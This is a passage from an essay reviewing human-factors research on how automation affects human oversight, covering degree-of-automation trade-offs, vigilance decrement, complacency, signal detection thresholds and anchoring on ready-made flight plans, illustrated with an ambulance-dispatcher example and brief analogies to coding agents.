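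When the automation failed, students using the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflict than those using the lower degree, a moderate difference (d = 0.46). Both groups resolved about the same proportion of the missed conflicts. The higher-degree group also raised fewer false alarms about pairs that would have passed safely, perhaps because the lower-degree system drew attention to those pairs. If oversight quality includes leaving correct work alone, neither group was clearly better at oversight. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well students handled routine conflicts, so the experiment tests only the recovery side of the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure.

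A common explanation for slow recovery is underload. If that were the main cause, students should have recovered worse when their workload was low.

Every three minutes the simulation paused, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues compared the two ratings before each failure with the student's own average. For each point that workload was above that average, the odds of resolving the missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. For example, if a student normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts (odds of 4 to 1), one extra point of workload would reduce this to about 70% (odds of 2.3 to 1), and a second point would reduce it to 57%.

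This is evidence that lowering an overseer's load can help her catch errors. The relationship held at both degrees of automation, though it looked somewhat steeper at the lower one, where extra workload also slowed the students down. Low workload doesn't seem to explain why the higher-degree group recovered more slowly, because that group reported only slightly less workload than the other and the difference was not significant (p = .08). A better explanation may be that these students had taken no part in judging the conflicts, but the experiment can't confirm this because it did not measure situation awareness.

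There are reasons to be careful with the workload result. An earlier experiment by the same research group tested 102 students on the same higher-degree system and found no effect of workload on recovery. After their trust had risen, students in that experiment recovered more slowly, whereas those in the new one resolved more of the missed conflicts. Heavy traffic may also have both raised the workload ratings and made the next conflict harder to spot, in which case reducing workload without reducing traffic would help less. And because failures came about every fifteen minutes, none of the students had the long, uneventful watch in which underload is most likely. These inconsistent results are a problem for adaptive automation, which changes how much the machine does according to the person's state.

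Automation could thus both help and hinder the dispatcher. On a busy night, a program that assigns the ambulances leaves her more capacity to spot the closure notice, but it also means she hasn't thought about any of the routes herself. The experiment suggests that both effects are real but doesn't show which is larger. That probably depends on how busy she would be without the program.

### The dispute over professional operators

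In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that students who have just learned a task may not behave like experienced operators. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students. One of these tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another tested active-duty personnel on a futuristic task that overlapped only partly with their own work. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

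The pilots' routine performance improved with more automation, while the controllers' results showed no significant difference on any measure. Of the four experiments, only the one with the controllers measured recovery, so the meta-analysis contained a single test of whether automation harms professionals' recovery at their own kind of work. The result was null but not very informative. When the automated aid was unreliable, the 20 controllers tended to do better without it than with it, but the difference was too small to establish with a sample of that size (p = .14).

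Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether real systems can be ranked by degree of automation. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had based their policies on a simple hierarchy of levels. Several of the airlines dropped the hierarchy because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off in many combinations that don't fit a single ranking. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe trying to grade six realistic nuclear scenarios by degree of automation and finding that they could produce almost any classification, depending on the formula. A coding agent that edits files freely but has to ask before it runs a command is just as hard to place. The difficulty of ranking real systems makes the trade-off less useful for choosing between products, but it doesn't affect experiments that change one thing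 at a time.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) tests for a trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure. It uses data from a 2002 experiment in which eight licensed crews operated a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. A computerised system helped the crews carry out operating procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. During a test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open and the automation could not go on to the next step. The crews had to work out that they could isolate the stuck valve by closing the block valve. Later disturbances opened the relief system again, so the problem came back under more pressing conditions.

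More automation had no significant effect on the crews' response times, workload or performance in handling the failure. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, whereas the trade-off predicts a decline.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied in 2020 with five objections:

- The valve failed, and the system that helped the crews with their procedures did not.
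- The measure of situation awareness did not capture what operators knew about the current state of the plant.
- The operators' own ratings supported the trade-off, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave them too little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- Without a measure of routine performance, the experiment could not compare routine work with recovery.

The objection about the valve seems weaker than it first appears, at least for planning assistance. An ambulance program that doesn't know the city has closed a bridge may also be working as designed, but the dispatcher will still regard its plan as the program's mistake. The important difference is that the automation in the simulator stopped at the stuck valve, which gave the crew a reason to look for a problem, while the ambulance program carries on and proposes a route over the bridge. The nuclear experiment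 is therefore better evidence of how professionals solve a problem that has interrupted the automation than of whether they notice an error that doesn't interrupt it.

The critics are persuasive on situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and Jamieson and Skraaning compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator could know that a relief valve matters without having noticed that it was open. Jamieson and Skraaning had practical reasons for using this measure, since freezing a realistic simulation interrupts the crew's work, but the improvement they found is not strong evidence against the trade-off.

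The operators' ratings are harder to interpret. With more automation, they reported worse cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop problems. Both effects were fairly large. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators may have disliked an unfamiliar tool. They may equally have sensed a risk that the scenarios did not bring out. The ratings describe how the work felt, and the experiment found no matching decline in the operators' performance.

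In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to criticism of the experiment's size by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. This raised the statistical power to 94%, but the effects on response time and performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and p = .70). The analysis could still have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a harmful effect as consistent as the one in the two Berlin experiments.

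The fifth objection is correct because the experiment provides evidence about the predicted drawback of automation but does not test its benefit to routine performance. An earlier experiment in a French simulator, which Jamieson and Skraaning also describe, measured both. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not significantly affect failure handling, situation awareness or workload. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. Participants also worked alone and could ignore the automated procedures.

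Wickens and colleagues concede that it remains an open question how far the trade-off applies to complex systems in real workplaces, although designers often treat it as a general law. When professionals know their plant and can see that the automation has stopped, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect automation to make recovery much worse. When the automation keeps running but is wrong, the nuclear experiments provide little evidence either way.

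Direct tests of how well professionals recover once automation has failed, which is the question in dispute, have remained scarce since 2020. Researchers have continued to study automation in simulated nuclear emergencies, but with a different focus. Qing, Liu and colleagues examined workload and situation awareness in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, and Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) examined workload at two levels of automation.

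### When more automation stops paying

Even if the trade-off is real, more automation can still be the right choice, because a large loss on rare occasions may matter less than a small gain on all the others. The balance depends on the failure rate. Let f be the proportion of cases that the automation gets wrong, a the average cost of a case when it works, and b the average cost when it fails. The expected cost per case is

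(1 − f) × a + f × b.

A higher degree of automation should lower a and, if the trade-off holds, raise b. Call the reduction in a the gain and the increase in b the loss. The two degrees cost the same when the failure rate is

f* = gain / (gain + loss).

Below this rate the higher degree is cheaper, and above it the lower degree is.

Suppose the ambulance service measures performance by the minutes of delay per call. (All the figures are invented.) At the lower degree of automation, the program displays drive times and the dispatcher assigns the ambulances. At the higher degree, the program proposes the assignments and the dispatcher reviews them. When the program is right, the average delay is 2 minutes at the lower degree and 1 minute at the higher. When the program is wrong, its mistake causes a delay of 4 minutes if the dispatcher catches it and 24 minutes if she misses it. She catches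 95% of the mistakes when she makes the assignments herself, but only 50% when she reviews finished plans. A mistake therefore causes an average delay of 5 minutes at the lower degree and 14 minutes at the higher.

The gain is 1 minute and the loss is 9, so the break-even failure rate is 1/10, or 10%.

| Failure rate | Expected delay, lower degree | Expected delay, higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.06 min | 1.26 min |
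| 10% | 2.30 min | 2.30 min |
| 20% | 2.60 min | 3.60 min |

The break-even rate is very sensitive to how well the dispatcher checks. If a better display let her catch 80% of mistakes in finished plans, the average delay from a failure at the higher degree would be 8 minutes instead of 14, and the program could be wrong in up to 25% of cases before the lower degree became preferable. The rate is just as sensitive to how the service weighs long delays. One extra minute may not harm a patient, but 24 may be fatal. If the service counts a missed mistake as 240 minutes to reflect this, the break-even rate falls to about 0.9%, and a program that errs in 2% of cases should no longer make the assignments.

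In the air traffic experiment, the loss was 12.1 seconds per failure. To be worthwhile, the higher degree of automation would have to save more than about 3 seconds on each routine conflict at the experiment's failure rate of 20%, or about an eighth of a second at a failure rate of 1%. These figures include only time and leave out the false alarms, which were more common at the lower degree.

The second figure is unreliable because the loss is unlikely to stay at 12.1 seconds when failures become that rare. People tend to check a reliable system less, so b may rise as f falls. To find out whether a program that errs once in a hundred cases is worth having, researchers would need to measure recovery at about that failure rate, which takes far more participants or far longer sessions. The formula also assumes that both degrees of automation fail equally often. A program that chooses ambulances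 can get the choice wrong as well as the drive times, so each degree needs its own failure rate.

An average failure rate can also mislead. The ambulance program might err in 2% of cases on ordinary nights and 30% on nights with road closures, which are one night in twenty. If all nights have the same number of calls, the average failure rate is 3.4%, well under the original break-even rate of 10%, so the service lets the program make the assignments every night. On nights with closures, the average delay is then 4.9 minutes, compared with 2.9 if the dispatcher had made the assignments herself.

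## Why people check reliable systems less over time

The break-even rate depends on how well the dispatcher checks, and her checks catch bad plans less often as the program gets better. Suppose the program improves from one bad plan in 20 to one in 500, and that checking a plan against the closures window takes 20 seconds. She used to find a bad plan for about every seven minutes of checking, and now it takes her nearly three hours to find one. Meanwhile, callers are waiting and crews want directions, and helping them has an immediate benefit. So she opens the window less often, and she approves the plan the next time the program sends an ambulance over a closed bridge.

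Psychologists have mostly studied this shift of attention separately from the vigilance decrement, which affects people even when they keep trying.

### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his 1948 clock test, people watched a pointer that moved in regular steps and reported its occasional double steps.

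*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research written for the US Army's tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of the two-hour session and then more slowly. In later studies, the vigilance decrement was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, it began within the first few minutes.

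*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, includes results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to a little over 50%. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that managers who respond to a missed error by telling everyone to be more careful may not help.

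A dispatcher's work is more complicated than watching a pointer, and studies of complicated tasks have had mixed results. In one well-known experiment, monitoring three displays at once made the decline in detection steeper. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Time on watch may therefore explain why the dispatcher overlooks a notice in her sixth hour, but it can't explain why she checked every plan in January and hardly any in June.

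### Too much work or too little

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that continuous watching uses up mental capacity, whereas psychologists had long assumed that it was easy and that people failed at it because they had too little stimulation. Helton and Russell (2015) point out that this capacity theory concerns the particular mental resources a task needs, not willpower in general. If the theory is right, planning assistance helps the dispatcher only if it leaves her with less watching to do. If an assistant takes over the planning but leaves her watching a screen for a rare bad plan, her job is harder than it seems.

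A rival theory holds that watching is so undemanding that the mind wanders. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe a version in which too little work lowers a person's arousal and attention withdraws from the task. Ian Robertson and his colleagues proposed in 1997 that repetition itself makes people mindless, so that they respond by routine. On either version, an assistant that makes a quiet night quieter should make oversight worse, and giving the dispatcher something interesting to do with the plans should improve it. (Pilots' thoughts wander in automated cockpits too.)

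Mark Young and Neville Stanton suggested in 2002 that people's attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. They had people drive a simulator with different amounts of automation while doing a side task. With more automation, drivers gave fewer correct side-task answers per second spent looking at that task. Young and Stanton concluded that the drivers had less attention available, but they may just have been in no hurry because they had time to spare. If the theory is right, a dispatcher using a planning assistant will cope worse with three calls and a bridge closure after a quiet hour than after a moderately busy one, even if her mind never wandered. A low workload rating would then overstate her spare capacity.

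Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested Robertson's idea in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They had 64 students inspect pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes, with a new picture every three seconds. One part in 20 was damaged. Half of the students pressed a key when they saw a damaged part, and the others pressed it for every part except the damaged ones. Robertson's group had designed the second procedure to encourage mindless responding. If mindlessness means putting in less effort, that procedure should have felt easier.

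Detection declined in both versions, and the two groups gave almost identical NASA-TLX workload ratings, near the top of the scale. Students who sorted playing cards gave much lower ratings. The watchers also ended up more distressed and less engaged than the card sorters.

This is good evidence that the watchers were making an effort. It is weaker evidence against mind-wandering, because bringing one's attention back to a dull screen also takes effort. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the high workload scores in such studies come mainly from mental demand and frustration, and a bored person might well report both. The card sorters also worked for only four minutes, so they had little time to get fed up.

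Measurements of blood flow to the brain are useful because they don't depend on what people report. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes experiments that used ultrasound to track the speed of blood in arteries supplying the brain. Over 30 to 40 minutes of watching a display, blood flow slowed as people detected fewer signals. It stayed level in people who looked at the same display with nothing to detect, although they presumably found it at least as boring.

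In one of these experiments, people monitored simulated air traffic for aircraft on a collision course, and a recorded voice said "look" shortly before one was due to appear. When the voice was always right, detection stayed level for the whole 40 minutes. Detection declined when the voice was right 80% or 40% of the time, and declined most when there was no voice. When the targets were faint, blood flow on the right side of the brain followed the same pattern. People can rest between cues that are always right, but they have to keep watching if the cues might be wrong.

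Still, in a demanding 12-minute task, detection fell while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman suggest that 12 minutes may be too short for the change in blood flow to appear. Even if so, much of the vigilance decrement normally appears in the first 15 minutes, so whatever causes this early decline doesn't seem to show up in blood flow.

Depletion has the best support when people must watch continuously for signals that are hard to see. This doesn't mean it applies to a dispatcher who approves one plan every ten minutes and can rest as much as she likes. Underload is a better explanation for a long night when nothing happens. According to the review of the field's first 75 years, no single explanation is likely to cover every case, which is probably right.

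### Something else to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) shows more directly how attention moves away from an automated task. In the experiment, 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

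After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one with variable reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

That second result suggests that participants with three tasks learned that one of them rarely needed attention, so they focused on the other two. Fatigue or boredom alone is hard to reconcile with the result, because detection was very good even though removing the other tasks should have made the session duller. The condition with several tasks is the relevant one for planning assistance, since an ambulance dispatcher always has other jobs, as does a programmer who starts a second agent while the first one runs.

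The experiment also complicates the idea that people stop checking because errors are rare, since the constant groups included people whose automation was steadily poor. Its performance never changed, and neither did that of the steadily good automation, so perhaps people stop paying attention to a system once they think they know what it is like. If so, a program that improves quickly and then stays the same for a year could be more of a problem than one that gets better and worse. However, the automation in the experiment malfunctioned far more often than a good planning program makes errors.

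In a more recent experiment, described in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recorded where 30 professionals looked while finding and shooting at enemy vehicles in a simulator. Participants also had to press a key whenever their own vehicle's speed, oil pressure or oil level went outside the normal range. These abnormal readings came once a minute, once every five minutes or never. As they became rarer, participants looked at the instruments significantly less and at the aiming point more.

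Pei and colleagues regard this as an improvement because the crew could concentrate on the fighting. They have a point. When an enemy tank is coming out of the woods, continuing to watch an oil gauge that is always normal does not make someone a better overseer.

### When less checking is sensible

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued more generally that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss events that happen between looks. To prove complacency, researchers must first work out how often the person should have looked and then show that she looked less often.

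*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. This could indicate complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so. They may have started with a poor strategy and slowly improved it. These conclusions depend on the penalties the model assigns, and in real work people often disagree about what those should be.

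For the dispatcher, a rough version of the calculation fits on one line. Checking a plan is worthwhile if

e × h × L > k,

where e is the probability that the plan is bad, h the probability that a check finds the fault, L the harm that finding it prevents, and k the cost of the check. In the earlier example, a mistake delayed the patient by 24 minutes if she missed it and 4 if she caught it, so L is 20 minutes. Let h be 95%, and assume that she would miss the fault without a check. The check costs the patient 20 seconds.

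When one plan in 20 is bad, the average check saves 57 seconds of delay, nearly three times as long as the check takes. When one in 500 is bad, it saves only about 2 seconds, so checking every plan makes patients wait longer on average. If the service again counts a missed mistake as 240 minutes of delay, the average check saves 27 seconds even at one in 500, slightly more than it takes. Whether a dispatcher who skips checks at that rate is being sensible or complacent therefore depends on how the service counts the harm of a missed mistake.

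To tell whether she was sampling sensibly or had become complacent, a service would need a record of when she opened the closures window as well as the error rate. Someone who samples sensibly should skip the window on an ordinary day and go back to it when the river floods or when a route crosses a bridge that has closed before. Skipping it during a flood would be much stronger evidence of complacency than skipping it on an ordinary day.

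Even a sensible person has trouble estimating the error rate, e, because she learns about errors mainly by catching them. If one plan in 20 is bad and she catches half, the program appears to err once in 40 plans. That seems to justify checking less, so she catches fewer errors, and the program appears even more reliable. Complaints from crews can break the cycle, but not every error produces one. Approval fatigue could start the same way.

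Language models may strengthen the effect. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, argues that the models' fluent explanations and careful caveats give the impression of an inner supervisor who would speak up if anything were wrong. He offers this as a worry rather than an experimental result, but the impression could well encourage automation bias.

### How much suspicion should be enough

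Besides deciding whether to check a plan, the dispatcher must decide how suspicious it has to seem before she stops it. A lower error rate should change that threshold too.

In signal detection theory, each plan she examines gives her some level of suspicion. Say that sound plans average 0 and faulty plans average 2, measured in standard deviations, so that d′ is 2, about the same as for the two dispatchers in the earlier example. The levels overlap, because some sound plans look odd and some faulty ones look fine. She stops every plan above a threshold t. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

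t = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′,

where

β = (sound plans / faulty plans) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

β says how much more typical of a faulty plan than of a sound one the evidence must be before stopping the plan is worthwhile. If one plan in 20 is bad and the two kinds of mistake cost the same, β is 19 and t is about 2.5. If one in 500 is bad, β is 499 and t is about 4.1. The table also gives the results when a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.

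| Cost of a miss | Bad plans | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bad plans missed per 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 1 in 20 | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 341 |
| Same as a false alarm | 1 in 500 | 4.11 | 1.8% | 0.002% | 19.6 |
| 100 times a false alarm | 1 in 20 | 0.17 | 97% | 43% | 16.8 |
| 100 times a false alarm | 1 in 500 | 1.80 | 58% | 3.6% | 8.4 |

When one plan in 500 is bad, and approving a bad plan does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the ideal dispatcher approves almost every plan. The employer is then paying for oversight that can almost never change the outcome.

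If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, her hit rate falls from 97% to 58% as the program improves, although she can tell good plans from bad as well as before and her new threshold is the best one. She still misses fewer bad plans in total, 8.4 per 10,000 plans instead of 16.8. With her old threshold, she would miss fewer than one but also stop more than 4,300 sound plans. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100, the total harm would be about 4,400 per 10,000 plans, compared with 1,200 under the new threshold. The old threshold would remain the best one only if a miss became 26 times as harmful as it was before.

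People seem to become less ready to report signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes, signals made up between 2% and 36% of events, and people had more hits and more false alarms when signals were more common. The history also finds that people usually become less ready to report a signal as a watch goes on. Researchers still dispute whether people also become less able to detect one. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that ability fell by an average of 0.73 standard deviations. Critics replied in 2016 that many tasks produce almost no false alarms. When people become more cautious on such a task, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely drop, and the calculation counts this as lost ability.

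People can be right to raise fewer alarms when problems are rare and still cut back too far. One explanation, called probability matching, is that people first overestimate how common signals are, then gradually match their number of alarms to the number of signals. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported it. If one plan in 500 is bad, a dispatcher who did this would stop about 20 plans in every 10,000. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she should stop about 370. With the same d′ of 2, matching would catch only three or four of the 20 bad plans, while the best threshold would catch eleven or twelve.

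## How a ready-made plan affects what the overseer notices and considers

The threshold calculation is based on the assumption that the dispatcher can tell good plans from bad equally well wherever the plans come from. But the dispatcher may be worse at judging a ready-made plan, because making a plan teaches people much of what they need to know to judge it.

For example, a pilot might be two minutes out of Cheyenne on the way to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered across his route. If he works out a new route himself, he learns its constraints. He can't fly over the storm straight ahead, because it reaches 43,000 feet and his aircraft can only climb to 33,000. He also learns what he has rejected and why, so if the eastern side gets worse, he already knows that going west means turbulence late in the flight. And he learns where the route could fail, because to draw a line between two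 storms he has to look at the gap and consider whether it will still be there in an hour.

The overseer sees a finished plan as a line on the map with an arrival time and a fuel figure. It doesn't show the rejected routes or any doubts about the gap, and the software may not have accounted for those doubts.

The pilot might judge this plan badly because he knows less about the situation. He might also anchor on it, so his judgement stays close to the first answer he saw even after he learns things that count against it. Or he might search less widely and never compare the plan with a better one. These problems need different remedies. Showing him a second route helps if he hasn't looked for one, but helps much less if he is anchored on the first. If he doesn't understand the weather, he can study both routes and still pick the wrong one.

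Anchoring can occur even when the first answer is worthless. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65. Unlike the wheel, a machine's plan usually contains real information, so staying close to it is often sensible.

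### Three versions of a flight planner

The flight from Cheyenne comes from an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They recruited 30 pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and randomly assigned ten to each version of a planning program. Every version displayed current and forecast weather and calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for any route. The versions differed in how a route came about:

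- Sketching: the pilot built a route by clicking on one waypoint after another.
- Constraints: he could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- Automatic: the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain. The pilot could still use the other two tools.

Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning the program and then solved the same four cases, in the same order, while thinking aloud. The computer's suggestions in the first two cases were reasonable, so the pilots had some reason to trust it by the time they reached the third, the flight from Cheyenne.

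### The gap between the storms

In that case, the automatic version proposed an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged and closed the gap. The route also passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense storm. The computer proposed it because it treated the forecast as certain. A western route was better, and the computer would suggest it if the user set the limits to light turbulence and light rain.

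| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In a longer account of the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about .30, so chance could easily explain the difference. The pilots' actions and comments are more informative than the totals.

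One pilot with the automatic version began by comparing the suggested route with the original one, before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route from Amarillo to Roswell. The display predicted moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of it, so he rejected it and took the computer's route. He told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer the western one.

A narrow search can't explain his choice, because he had drawn the better route himself. His wider search was typical, as nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one direction, significantly more than in the other groups. This count may slightly overstate how much they explored, since they started with one route already drawn. Several rejected the western route because of the same turbulence, saw no other plausible option and fell back on the computer's suggestion. Layton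 and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots did check the plan, but they seem to have held the alternative to a stricter standard, as one would expect if they had anchored on the eastern route.

The way the pilots checked the routes also favoured the computer's. The computer had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so its route was bound to look better when pilots compared the two on a display of forecast turbulence. But the forecast could be wrong, and comparing the routes against it would not reveal that. A programmer who checks an agent's work with tests the agent wrote has much the same problem, since if the agent misread a requirement, both the code and the tests may be wrong.

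Making a plan gives people a chance to learn about the situation, but pilots who planned without a suggestion could still choose badly. The one pilot who sketched the eastern route picked each waypoint separately. From Pueblo he chose Amarillo, because it was farther from the storm on the other side, and from Amarillo he chose Wichita Falls. He never considered whether going east was better overall than going west, and he too said afterwards that west was clearly preferable. Another pilot sketched a route around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western one.

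The constraints version is harder to interpret because its pilots decided what to ask for. One pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, received the western route and took it. Another asked for no turbulence and no rain, received the eastern route, examined the weather further and then sketched his own route west. Pilots in this group both requested the suggestion and shaped it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of any difference from the automatic group came from seeing the suggestion later.

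### What drawing a route made pilots look at

Knowledge and search seem to have mattered more in the first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. A line of thunderstorms blocked the original route, and all 30 pilots went north of the storms. Of the 20 who could get a suggestion from the computer, 18 took its route, which turned back towards the destination close to the storms. Two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, while six stayed farther north. The differences between the groups were significant (p < .004).

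Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one waypoint. Pilots who sketched had to choose where to go from there, so they zoomed in and saw how close the shorter path came to the storm. That led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and one mentioned what to do "if the system moved further north". Most of the others looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, saw that it avoided the storm and accepted it. All ten pilots who sketched displayed the network of airways, which they could have used to build a different route, but only five of the ten with the automatic version did.

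The pilots with suggestions also searched less. None of the 20 worked out a southern route in detail, whereas among the ten who sketched, four worked out routes on both sides of the storm. The computer's route was reasonable and fuel-efficient, so accepting it was not a mistake. The case shows that a finished plan can stop people from thinking about how it might fail, but not that they would have chosen better if they had.

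The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they hadn't realised that this would matter in the first case. Much like the pilots, they had looked at the computer's route and failed to consider the weather around it.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, extended the evidence to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They conclude that a suggestion that arrives while people are still evaluating the problem can influence how they assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. If so, a warning to "consider alternatives" may come too late, because the person has already interpreted the weather in a way that makes the computer's route look sensible.

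### When the machine's plan is better

In the second case, by contrast, pilots who could get the computer's suggestions chose the better route more often. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but the winds made the northern route clearly better. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the ten who sketched had never looked at the map of winds. The computer suggested the northern route, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could get its suggestions went north (p < .044 for the difference between the groups).

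Staying close to the first proposal helps when the proposal is good, and can even make up for missing knowledge. Of the ten pilots with the constraints version, only three looked at the winds, but nine took the northern route. Most of the group therefore chose the right route without checking the winds that made it right. Judged only by their choices, they planned well, but if the wind forecast had changed, many of them wouldn't have known that it affected their route.

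We can use the two cases to roughly estimate the break-even failure rate for suggestions. If we take the automatic group as the comparison, suggestions in the second case removed a 40% chance of an eight-minute delay, an expected gain of 3.2 minutes. In the third, they raised the chance of choosing the poor route from 10% to 40%, an expected loss of 0.3 × H, where H is the harm from choosing a poor route, in minutes of delay.

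If one suggestion in ten is poor, suggestions are a net benefit only if H is less than 96 minutes. If one in a hundred is poor, H can be as high as 1,056 minutes, or nearly 18 hours. An airline might well consider encountering a severe thunderstorm worse than a 96-minute delay, so a one-in-ten error rate would be hard to defend. These numbers come from ten pilots per group and one flight of each kind, and suggestions would probably help less on most flights than on the one from Oakland.

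Suggestions also had less influence when there were fewer options to consider. In the fourth case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, pilots facing a single storm could take a northern route, take a southern route, or climb above the weather. The computer suggested the northern route, which seven of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose, compared with five in each of the other groups. The difference was not significant. A third of all the pilots chose the southern route, accepting three more minutes and about 2% more fuel to stay clear of a storm moving northeast. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, so an overseer who departs from the machine's plan may value safety and fuel differently.

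### Measuring the loss of awareness

The pilots' remarks suggest that they understood the weather less well when the computer did the planning, but nobody tested what they knew. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris did test this in a 1995 experiment on navigation decisions for a car journey. Some people decided alone, some shared the decision in various ways with an expert system (a program that applies rules based on human expertise), and some left it to the system entirely.

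In a study by Endsley and Kiris, people who had left decisions to an expert system took longer to make the next decision when the system failed. They perceived the facts about as well as people who had decided for themselves, but understood them less well. People who had shared the decisions with the system were less affected. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

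This fits the flight from Cheyenne. All 30 pilots looked at the weather radar, so those who accepted the poor route had seen the storms on either side of it. Several of them apparently failed to connect the storms with the possibility that the gap would close. A display that made the storms more prominent might therefore have changed little.

Jessica Marquez and Mary Cummings later found that more computer assistance improved performance but reduced situation awareness among participants planning paths for astronauts exploring the surface of another world. The cost of the paths came within 35% of the lowest possible with the lower level of assistance and within a few percent with the higher level. Participants also finished about a minute and a half sooner with the higher level, but they showed signs of automation bias. That is a good exchange for a path over well-mapped ground, but the lost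 awareness becomes a problem when the map is wrong or the astronauts' goal changes on the way.

People may also lose some of their ability to plan. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, participants first planned a flight by hand. Over the next three sessions, one group continued by hand, another alternated between manual planning and automation, and the third used only automation. Everyone then planned by hand again. When sessions were two weeks apart, the automation-only group's performance fell the most, and its workload was the highest. Lack of practice is enough to explain this, since the manual group had three extra sessions of planning by hand. An overseer who rarely plans also lacks practice, so she may struggle to judge a plan even when it comes with all its constraints and rejected options.

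### A software project planned by a language model

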